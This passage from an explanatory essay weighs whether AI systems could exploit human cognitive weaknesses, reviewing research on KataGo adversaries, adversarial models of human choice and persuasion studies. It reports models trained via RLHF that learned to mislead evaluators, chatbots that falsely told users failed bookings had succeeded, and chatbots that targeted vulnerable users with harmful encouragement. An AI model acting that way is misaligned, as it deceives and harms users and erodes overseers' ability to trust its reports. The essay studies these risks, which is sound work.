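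However, the list probably includes some biases that aren't real, as well as omitting some that are. Other laboratories looked for some of the later additions, such as flag priming, and did not find them. The number of named biases is therefore a poor guide to how many real ones remain undiscovered.

People are poor at noticing the influence of the biases that psychologists have named, and there is no obvious reason why they should be better at noticing biases that haven't been identified. A user's feeling that a chatbot has not influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't, even if she knows all the named biases.

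These findings are much weaker evidence of how many unknown biases there are or how strong they might be. An experiment on anchoring makes the existence of another bias more plausible, but it measures only anchoring, so we can't use it to work out whether the other bias would move someone's estimate by 1% or by 50%. Researchers may well have found many of the largest effects first, because those are the easiest to notice. The findings also don't show that people would miss every unfamiliar deception. Participants in the classic experiments usually had no opponent, little to lose and no opportunity to check the answer elsewhere, and all of these can make a difference outside the laboratory.

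### Cognitive uncontainability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who wrote the 2006 survey of biases, has developed a more general version of the worry. He calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves.

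In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents this reasoning as a proof that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter-than-human system will do, but accepts that people could still make statistical predictions that are better than chance. The proof also concerns predicting a strategy in advance, whereas the target of a deception only has to recognise the strategy when it is in use. That can be much easier, just as people who fail to solve a puzzle often understand the answer as soon as they see it.

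According to Arbital, an AI system that is less competent than people overall could still be uncontainable, because it could surprise them by searching among possibilities that humans find hard to explore. But a very intelligent system can be containable if it has few enough options. For example, even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategies.

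Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to our intelligence, if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to find all the best strategies and we don't understand its workings well enough to rule out outcomes with confidence. Noughts and crosses is the opposite, but he considers nearly all real situations rich, or at least possibly rich. Chess on paper has fixed rules, but someone playing in a real room could also annoy the opponent, bribe the referee or swap the pieces while nobody is looking.

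*Strong* uncontainability occurs when an agent uses facts we don't know, so we would not expect its strategy to work even if we saw the plan. In Yudkowsky's example, someone from the tenth century who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room. If you showed him the blueprint of an air conditioner, he would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

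Yudkowsky expects human psychology to be a domain of this kind. The reasons, which Yampolskiy quotes, are that psychology seems very complicated, much of it is unknown, and the exploits already discovered were often surprising. A historical argument also supports this expectation. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the strategies of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, and we have no particular reason to think we are the first generation to understand how everything works.

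The tenth-century householder would not understand how the air conditioner worked, but he would notice that the room had become cold. The result of deception is harder to notice, and so more worrying, because a false belief feels the same as a true one to the person who holds it.

The argument about unfamiliar strategies doesn't require strong uncontainability. A tactic could be easy to understand once explained and still succeed against everyone who hasn't heard the explanation.

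### KataGo and the ring of stones

One such tactic works against a computer program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. During training, the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could look up how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

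The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent such passes, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked in 97% of games, even at settings where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

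The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it still beats KataGo. It fits Arbital's description of a less competent agent that searches where others don't. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games with a search so large that a single move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

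KataGo supports the claim that a list of weaknesses people draw up may be incomplete. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against the program and studied with it for years, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. But after the adversary found the ring strategy, one member of the team, a strong Go player, learnt it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

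Training KataGo against the tactic gave it only limited protection. Its developer added positions with such rings to the training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variant of the original strategy. They also tried nine rounds of alternately improving the attack and the defence. The final version of KataGo rarely lost to the attacks it had trained against, but a newly trained adversary beat it 81% of the time. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

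People handle these variants much better. Tseng and colleagues report that the variants are about equally hard for a human to defend against, and that a novice can easily learn the defence. Encouragingly, once somebody has identified a tactic, a person who understands why it works can often recognise it in a new form, though this doesn't help the first people to meet it.

KataGo shows that a highly skilled player can still be vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies, and that this weakness isn't peculiar to humans, but it doesn't show that people are equally easy to exploit. The adversary could practise millions of moves against an opponent that never changed, whereas people learn from their losses and an adversary has no copy of them to practise on. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the weakness comes from KataGo having learnt by playing only against itself. People learn from dealing with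 many different people, including some who try to deceive them. Experiments are needed to find out whether a machine can find comparable weaknesses in human choices.

### Checking interests and outcomes

People don't always have to recognise a tactic to resist it. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes three ways of contesting a message: arguing with its content, questioning its source and objecting to the tactic. Only the last requires knowing what the tactic is. People also resist by avoiding messages they dislike or by giving more weight to information that suits them. A stubborn person may be safe from a brilliant strategy because he ignores the message, but he will also miss good advice.

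Suppose the laptop buyer knows that the retailer earns more from expensive machines. She can write down what she needs before opening the chat, then compare the recommendation with independent reviews. This works even if she doesn't know how the chatbot is trying to influence her. Yampolskiy's distinction between predicting a system's steps and predicting its outcome supports this approach. Deep Blue's developers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Similarly, a buyer who knows what the seller wants can predict which way she is likely to be pushed.

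For this to work, she needs some idea of the other party's interests, an outcome she can assess, and evidence the other party doesn't control. A laptop purchase can supply all three. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of a war may have none of them. The company's interest in the answer is unclear, no event will later prove her belief right or wrong, and she may do all her further reading through the same chatbot.

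It also matters how early a mistake is discovered. KataGo's estimate eventually reflected the loss, but too late to save the stones. A buyer can return a laptop within a few weeks, so discovering the mistake late may do her little harm, but few people can return a house or take back a vote.

Something also has to prompt the target to check. Fransen and colleagues link all three ways of contesting a message mainly to a concern about deception. They also note that people argue less with stories than with open advocacy because a story's persuasive purpose is less obvious. If an unfamiliar strategy doesn't look like persuasion, the target may never question the source or compare prices. The remedy is to check important decisions routinely, even when nothing seems wrong.

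### What can a text channel carry?

A chatbot that can only send text can't lock a door, drug someone's drink or change the temperature of a room. Its options may be few enough to limit what any strategy could achieve, however clever the system is. Decades of research on message design are consistent with this, since choosing one kind of wording or appeal over another usually makes little difference to how persuasive a message is.

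Go shows that limiting an opponent's options is not enough by itself. The adversary had at most a few hundred legal moves at each turn, and Tseng and colleagues chose the game partly because this should have made defence easier. Written language offers far more possibilities than a Go board. A person who reads a message can also act on it outside the conversation by transferring money, sharing a password or persuading someone else.

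KataGo could not leave the game or get information about it from anywhere else, and it had to respond to every move. Someone discussing a laptop purchase with an AI system by text can close the window, sleep on the decision and ask a friend who repairs computers. People are safest in such conversations when the text is a small part of what they know about the matter, and this protection weakens as they rely on the same system for more of their information.

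### How many strong strategies remain?

The past surprises in Yudkowsky's argument show that people were bad at predicting exploits, but they don't show that many more exploits remain or that any of those are powerful. Explorers, for example, were surprised by several continents but eventually found them all.

People may already have found the easy ways to exploit human credulity. Nobody had much to gain from beating KataGo with absurd play, so its weaknesses could survive years of public use. By contrast, merchants, preachers, politicians and confidence tricksters have spent thousands of years looking for ways to influence people, and the successful ones had a strong incentive to repeat what worked. If there were a simple method of making anyone believe anything, it would probably be known by now.

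We can learn less from this history about strategies that human persuaders could not have carried out. No salesman could remember everything a customer had told him over three years, or try ten thousand versions of a sentence on different people and compare the results. Yudkowsky can also point out that psychology has no equivalent of the chemical laws that rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We can't prove that no sequence of words would persuade a careful person to hand over her savings. But our inability to prove this isn't evidence that such a sequence exists, and the modest effects of most persuasion make it unlikely for most people.

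In the Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues' new adversaries found one attack quite unlike the ring, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, but most of the reliable attacks were further versions of it. If human judgement is similar, a capable AI system might find few new kinds of weakness but many new ways to exploit the old ones. An unfamiliar strategy could then be a form of anchoring or selective omission that differs enough from the textbook examples to get past someone who had learnt only those.

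## Can machines find weaknesses in human judgement that nobody has listed?

The program that beat KataGo could practise against a fixed copy of it. Nobody has a copy of a person, but researchers can make a rough substitute by training a neural network to predict people's choices in a particular task. They can then use a second program to search the substitute for weaknesses, and test on real people whatever it finds. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan did this for three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020).

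### Practising on a copy

Dezfouli and colleagues started from records of people playing each game normally, with nobody trying to influence them. They used the records to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier events forward from one step to the next. After each choice, the network took in what the player had done and what reward had followed, updated its summary, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training reduced the following quantity, added up over all players and choices:

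loss = −Σ log(probability the network gave to the choice the player made)

A choice that the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.1 adds 2.3. The network therefore improves by predicting what people do, whether or not it is sensible. Training requires no list of biases or theory of why people choose as they do. The copies were also tiny, and those of human players had between three and ten units, according to the paper's supplement.

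Next, Dezfouli and colleagues froze the copy and trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary tried different moves, scored points when the copy behaved as the researchers had specified, and gradually shifted towards the moves that scored best. The researchers used the copy because the adversary needed far too many games to train on people directly.

Finally, the adversary played against new people. In two of the games, the copy tracked each player's real choices, so its summary was a running estimate of that player's state. The adversary used this estimate to choose its moves.

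### What happened in the three games

In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiley face whenever they earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to get players to pick the target square, which the researchers had chosen, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The 157 players picked the target 70% of the time.

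The adversary could do this because players saw the result only for the square they had picked. In simulations, it began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the copy had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where they went unseen. It also switched to rewarding the target only some of the time, which kept the habit going and saved rewards for later. One simulated player tended to try the other square once and go straight back if it found nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for the next turn.

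These tactics depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, then tried that adversary on the copy of human players. The copy chose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% against the adversary trained on it.

The players may not have made a mistake, however. Someone who sees the left square rewarded more often than the right has good reason to prefer it, unless she suspects that the rewards depend on her earlier choices. Learning from rewards is the kind of rule Gigerenzer defends, and here the adversary controlled the rewards. Some of the 20-point shift may therefore come from hidden information rather than bias, and the experiment can't separate the two.

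Another game tested self-control. In each of 350 trials, players had to press the space bar if a common shape appeared and hold back if a rare one did. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes and got no feedback on the player's performance. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people in the training data had made more errors. It still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have made players more alert.

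The last game, about trust, had ten rounds. In each round, a player received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with a trustee. The investment tripled, and the trustee decided how much of the tripled sum to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously early on, cut repayments sharply once players were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 players than a trustee that repaid at random.

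They also trained a version to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and this narrowed the gap. For example, if a player invested 10 units, the trustee received 30 and returned about a third, leaving each side with roughly 20. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair or unfair outcome, depending on what its designers reward.

### Could the players have named the tactics?

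Dezfouli and colleagues don't report asking players what they had noticed, but the tactics give some indication. Confidence tricksters win trust with small repayments and then keep the money. Tired people make careless mistakes, and psychologists have known for decades that occasional rewards can sustain a habit. Most adults could recognise the trust tactic from a description, and many of the players probably recognised it by the end, when it was too late to do anything about it.

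Hiding one square's rewards is harder to name. A player could understand the tactic at once if somebody explained it, so it is not strong uncontainability, in which the target wouldn't expect the plan to work even after seeing it. But she could hardly have detected it during the game, because the evidence was always under the square she hadn't picked. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the adversaries exploit generalised forms of the traditional biases, but leave the exact relationship to later research.

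So the search mostly rediscovered known weaknesses. It was new in finding them from records of ordinary behaviour, without instructions on what to look for, and in working out when to use each one on a particular player. The stakes were a few cents, so players had little reason to be wary.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, consider how an attacker could time an AI adviser's errors to exploit people who rely on it. If the adviser is right on the first few tasks, people check its advice less carefully and can then miss a serious error. If it errs often, they stop relying on it and the attacker loses all influence. In their simulations, a few well-timed attacks could be more effective than frequent ones. The people were simulated too, so the results show what would happen if trust rises and falls as the model assumes.

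### Pictures that mislead machines and people

Researchers can search for weaknesses in human vision in a similar way, using image-recognition networks as stand-ins for human vision. A slight change to a photograph can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon, while a person sees only a little noise. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) extended these attacks to people who saw the picture only briefly.

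*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. In one example, people saw two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one altered to shift networks' classifications towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. In the subtlest versions, no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People still chose the version altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. The figure for a network not used to design the images was 85.3%.

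The human figure would result if the alteration decided 4% of trials and people guessed on the rest. The equivalent for the network is 71%. Larger alterations affected people more, but people made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them directly what a single picture showed.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, an earlier study of other adversarial images, found that people agreed only weakly with networks, and that agreement fell to near chance after controls for the choice of images and of possible answers. That is a reason for caution, but Veerabadran and colleagues ran several controls of their own. In one, they mirrored the alteration, which kept the amount of noise the same but put it in the wrong places, and people still preferred the version the networks did. So there does seem to be a small effect. It would hardly matter to one person, but it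 might matter to somebody who shows a picture to millions. Veerabadran and colleagues tested judgements such as which picture looks more like a cat, and they leave open whether such changes could make a politician look more trustworthy.

A copy that resembles people more closely may produce much stronger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) compared ordinary networks with ones trained to resist adversarial changes. Changes designed with the ordinary networks barely affected people. With the resistant networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category at the most effective size of change.

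That figure should be read carefully because the changes were about ten times as large as those the networks had been trained to resist. If a change effectively draws a dog into the picture, someone who reports a dog has made no error. The 2018 study faced the same problem of definition, because people can't be fooled if the right answer is whatever they see. It counted the label people gave the unaltered picture as correct, assuming that small changes don't alter the true category. That assumption becomes weaker as the changes get larger.

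### Human approval as a search

Dezfouli and colleagues searched for weaknesses deliberately, but chatbot developers may do so unintentionally through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a language model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model thus serves as the copy and the language model as the adversary.

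*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. Developers would like these to be the same, but training directly optimises only the reward model's prediction, and the other two may or may not rise with it. If people tend to approve of confident answers with plenty of statistics, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. Training will then favour them even when the statistics are invented, and even if nobody knows that people have this weakness.

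Wen and colleagues tested this with real people. In one task, 35 readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) was correct, with the help of a language model's argument. In the other, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved more of their answers, including more wrong ones.

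| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted verdicts on arguments about the passages | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

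The evaluators made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. The trained model invented more plausible evidence, stopped contradicting itself, and made subtler errors in causal reasoning. Its programs were harder to read, so the student evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's faulty attempt passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a student wrote.

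People already know that a short check can miss an error and that a quotation can be false, so none of these weaknesses is a new bias. The training adapted the models' mistakes to the checks that these particular people were likely to make, which is closer to learning their habits than to discovering a flaw in the human mind.

### The dispute over Wen's experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the setup cut the passages so short during training that, in about 86–88% of cases, the language model did not have enough information to work out the answer. The reward model saw no passage at all, so it could not have recognised a right answer. Under these conditions, the language model could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models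 answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then repeated one of the two question-answering setups with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of the truth. In another run, they kept the newer language model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore looks fragile, although it is unclear which of the other changes stopped the fall. They did not repeat the human study, retrain the models for the other question-answering setup, or rerun the programming experiment, in which the code had also cut short about a third of the problems.

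*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that widely used training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. They also withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long document.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces these effects, and it means the figures in the table shouldn't be applied to commercial chatbots. But the real evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor the judge can determine the truth. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a system searching for approval exploits people mainly when it can't succeed honestly. With the full passages, giving correct answers was the easier way to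 score. A user who asks about the causes of a war and can't check the answer is more like Wen's reward model than like a judge who has read the book.

### Learning whom to mislead

Machines can also search for vulnerable people rather than better tactics. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Micah Carroll, who co-led the study, later advised on the critique of Wen and colleagues, so at least one person involved in that critique takes the danger seriously.

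In one setting, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or discouraged the user from making the trip. In another setting, a chatbot acting as a therapist learnt to encourage users who described harmful temptations such as drug use, because those users rewarded encouragement.

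Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy experiment so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learnt to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations from such a system has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

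The researchers also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the safety scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Vulnerable users may be harder to identify in real life than in the simulation, because Williams and colleagues had asked for descriptions implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users may give fainter clues. Encouraging people to do what they already want to do is also an old tactic. But the result would hold even if only a few users were vulnerable, as long as the system could identify them. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that training on user ratings has already created incentives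 for commercial systems to mislead users. They consider this importantly different from training on the ratings of paid evaluators, which Wen and colleagues meant to study.

Both experiments are old for this field, and their language models had only seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But the rerun of Wen's experiment suggests that earning approval honestly may also be easier for a more capable model.

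### From games to conversation

Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a separate model of human players for each of the three games they attacked, using data from hundreds of people per game. A general model of human choice might save an attacker this work. The best-known attempt at one is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments, and reported that it could predict choices in experiments that were not in its training data. Critics including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that a model can predict people's answers without arriving at them the way people do.

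Whether a copy gets the right answers for the right reasons matters even to an attacker who only needs to predict what people will do, because the adversary deliberately steers the copy into situations that rarely occur in ordinary play, where its predictions are least reliable. A copy that is right for the wrong reasons is likely to fail in those situations, and the adversary may then find a weakness that no human shares. Dezfouli and colleagues warn of this problem and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. Even so, their adversary did better against the copy of players in the squares game (76%) than against people (70%). They propose testing each attack on people, retraining the copy on the results and repeating the process. A general model like Centaur could give this process a better starting point, but the tests would still be needed.

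Conversation is also much harder to copy than a choice between two squares. In the games, the adversary had at most five moves to choose from, its success was easy to score, and the same decision came up between ten and 350 times. The laptop buyer makes one purchase in six years. Someone who consults a chatbot every day and rates its answers comes closer to the conditions in which these searches worked. Even so, none of these experiments found a new, strong weakness that most people share and that a chatbot could exploit through conversation alone.

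Few researchers have looked for such weaknesses. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt with human factors in any depth. Their filter relied on keywords and on how closely abstracts matched set descriptions, so it may have missed some. Much more research exists on language models trained to persuade, and it directly measures how people's beliefs change in real conversations.

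## Do persuasive AI systems work by exploiting biases?

A chatbot could change someone's mind by exploiting a bias, giving good reasons, or both. Researchers can fairly easily measure how far an opinion moves, but finding out why it moved is harder. One approach is to test whether chatbots given a list of psychological tactics are more persuasive than chatbots with the same aim but no list.

### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

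Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tried this with 233 participants and three versions of GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either about purchases or about emotional problems. Someone choosing a fitness tracker, for example, read about a buyer's needs and budget and saw four unbranded products. One suited the buyer. The others were an apparent scam, an over-budget product with needless features, and a product that was cheap at first but needed a subscription that would eventually break the budget. In the emotional situations, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones included withdrawing and blaming oneself.

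Participants rated the four options, chatted with one of three versions of the model for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had the hidden aim of promoting one of the harmful options. Its instructions offered 100 points for success, 50 if the user chose a different harmful option, and none if the user chose the best one. The third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three received the participant's scores on a short personality test.

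Both manipulative versions made participants more likely than the neutral version did to rate the promoted option above the best one. The table shows how many times higher the odds were. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Situation | Hidden aim only | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional problems | 5.52 | 5.71 |

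If a hypothetical 20% of people preferred the harmful product after talking to the neutral version, multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise that share to 57%, and multiplying them by 7.96 would raise it to 67%.

Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics helped overall. With about 39 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate benefit, and the purchase figures are consistent with one. The second version also had tactics to draw on without the list, because GPT-4o had already learnt from a great deal of text about persuasion and its instructions were to consider the weaknesses that go with the participant's personality. The list may therefore have added little. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for biases, but it does show that an operator who knows no psychology can misuse a chatbot just by giving it a hidden aim.

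Biases may not explain all of the effect. Participants couldn't look up reviews of a fictional fitness tracker, so they had little to check the chatbot's claims against, and they had no money at stake. Their comments suggested that they didn't expect a chatbot to have a hidden motive. Sabour and colleagues think people are especially unlikely to notice this kind of influence when the subject is emotional.

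*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan et al., 2026) reports much larger effects from specific tactics. Its 120 participants received neutral answers and answers that cited an authority, pressed for a quick decision or claimed that most people agreed. On an index of "behavioral vulnerability" from 0 to 1, appeals to authority scored 0.58 and neutral answers 0.22. This is weak evidence because the researchers built the index themselves from compliance, poorly calibrated trust and emotional reactions, so a message that alarmed people would raise the score even if they then ignored it.

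Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers explicitly told the model to try to manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2026), in its summary of the work, reports that success in one area did not predict success in another. If the model had found a general way to exploit human judgement, success in manipulating people about money should have carried over to health. Its success seems to have depended more on the subject than anchoring does, since anchoring held for all four of the quantities that the Many Labs project asked about.

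### Debaters and canvassers

Other experiments compare AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with a language model about a non-political topic. The effects in the table are differences from that group, in points on the scale.

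| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research and five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

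The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions that everyone argued for, and they earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI systems' effect. The canvassers had typically already had about 10,000 conversations. Even so, the largest estimated effect for any of the 275 people who argued in the first two studies was 9.9 points, while the AI systems' effect was 13.9. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

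Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters study the AI system. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the system, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the system would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect grew by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error from −0.5 to 2.5. They trailed the AI systems in the same study by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it.

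Limiting the AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed worked much better. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI systems had averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write a message.

In all of these political conversations, the researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information. They chose this strategy because it had worked best in earlier experiments, but the results don't show how well the same systems would have done by exploiting biases.

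### What happened to donations and opinions

In the last of the four studies, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. One group talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity, and another talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI system raised it by 21.3p. More people donated after talking to the AI system, and those who donated gave more.

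Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might prompt a donation. Some, such as building from small commitments to larger ones or making people expect regret, are standard influence tactics. The AI system scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions called only for facts. It may have used the tactics anyway, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who feel convinced may rate their partner highly on everything. The system also scored higher on empathy and on how enjoyable it was to talk to.

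Most of the effects wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the political studies rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, participants who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later gave about the same amount whether they had talked to the AI system, a canvasser or neither.

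A single conversation therefore has little effect on beliefs after several months. But a temporary effect may be enough to get a donation, a signature or a vote. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might also hear the arguments again before the effect fades, though nobody has tested this over a comparable period.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI systems' lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Britain built fewer homes last year than the year before" would count, but "we owe it to young people to build more" would not. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 under the limits on speed and length.

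Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship was about as close among the human groups alone. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or a machine made no clear difference. The limits on speed and length lowered listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learnt by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, a pattern this explanation also predicts.

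The data fit other explanations less well. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so their advantage didn't come from sounding more certain. Conversations with the slowed-down systems lasted just as many turns as those with the others, so longer conversations can't explain the difference either. When human persuaders relied on stories, shared values or careful listening instead of facts, they were no more persuasive.

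The 89% describes averages for whole groups, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual listeners, so it doesn't show that counting the claims in a single conversation would predict its effect nearly as well. The limits also changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, so that comparison alone can't isolate the effect of the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

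A rough calculation suggests that claim density could explain why coaching helped the debaters so little. The ordinary AI systems made three times as many claims as the slowed-down ones, and their effect was 4.2 points larger, or about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, which at the same rate should have gained them about one and a half points. They gained 1.0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. On this account, the coaching failed because the debaters could not type fast enough to use what they had learnt.

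The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, however. The 54% increase amounted to 1.6 claims, so the debaters must have made about three claims per conversation before the coaching and between four and five afterwards. Yet they did as well as the slowed-down systems, which made about twelve, so each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive on average. They may have chosen better arguments or responded more closely to what the listener had said. At their normal speed, AI systems seem to make enough additional claims to outweigh whatever the best humans do better.

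### The cost in accuracy

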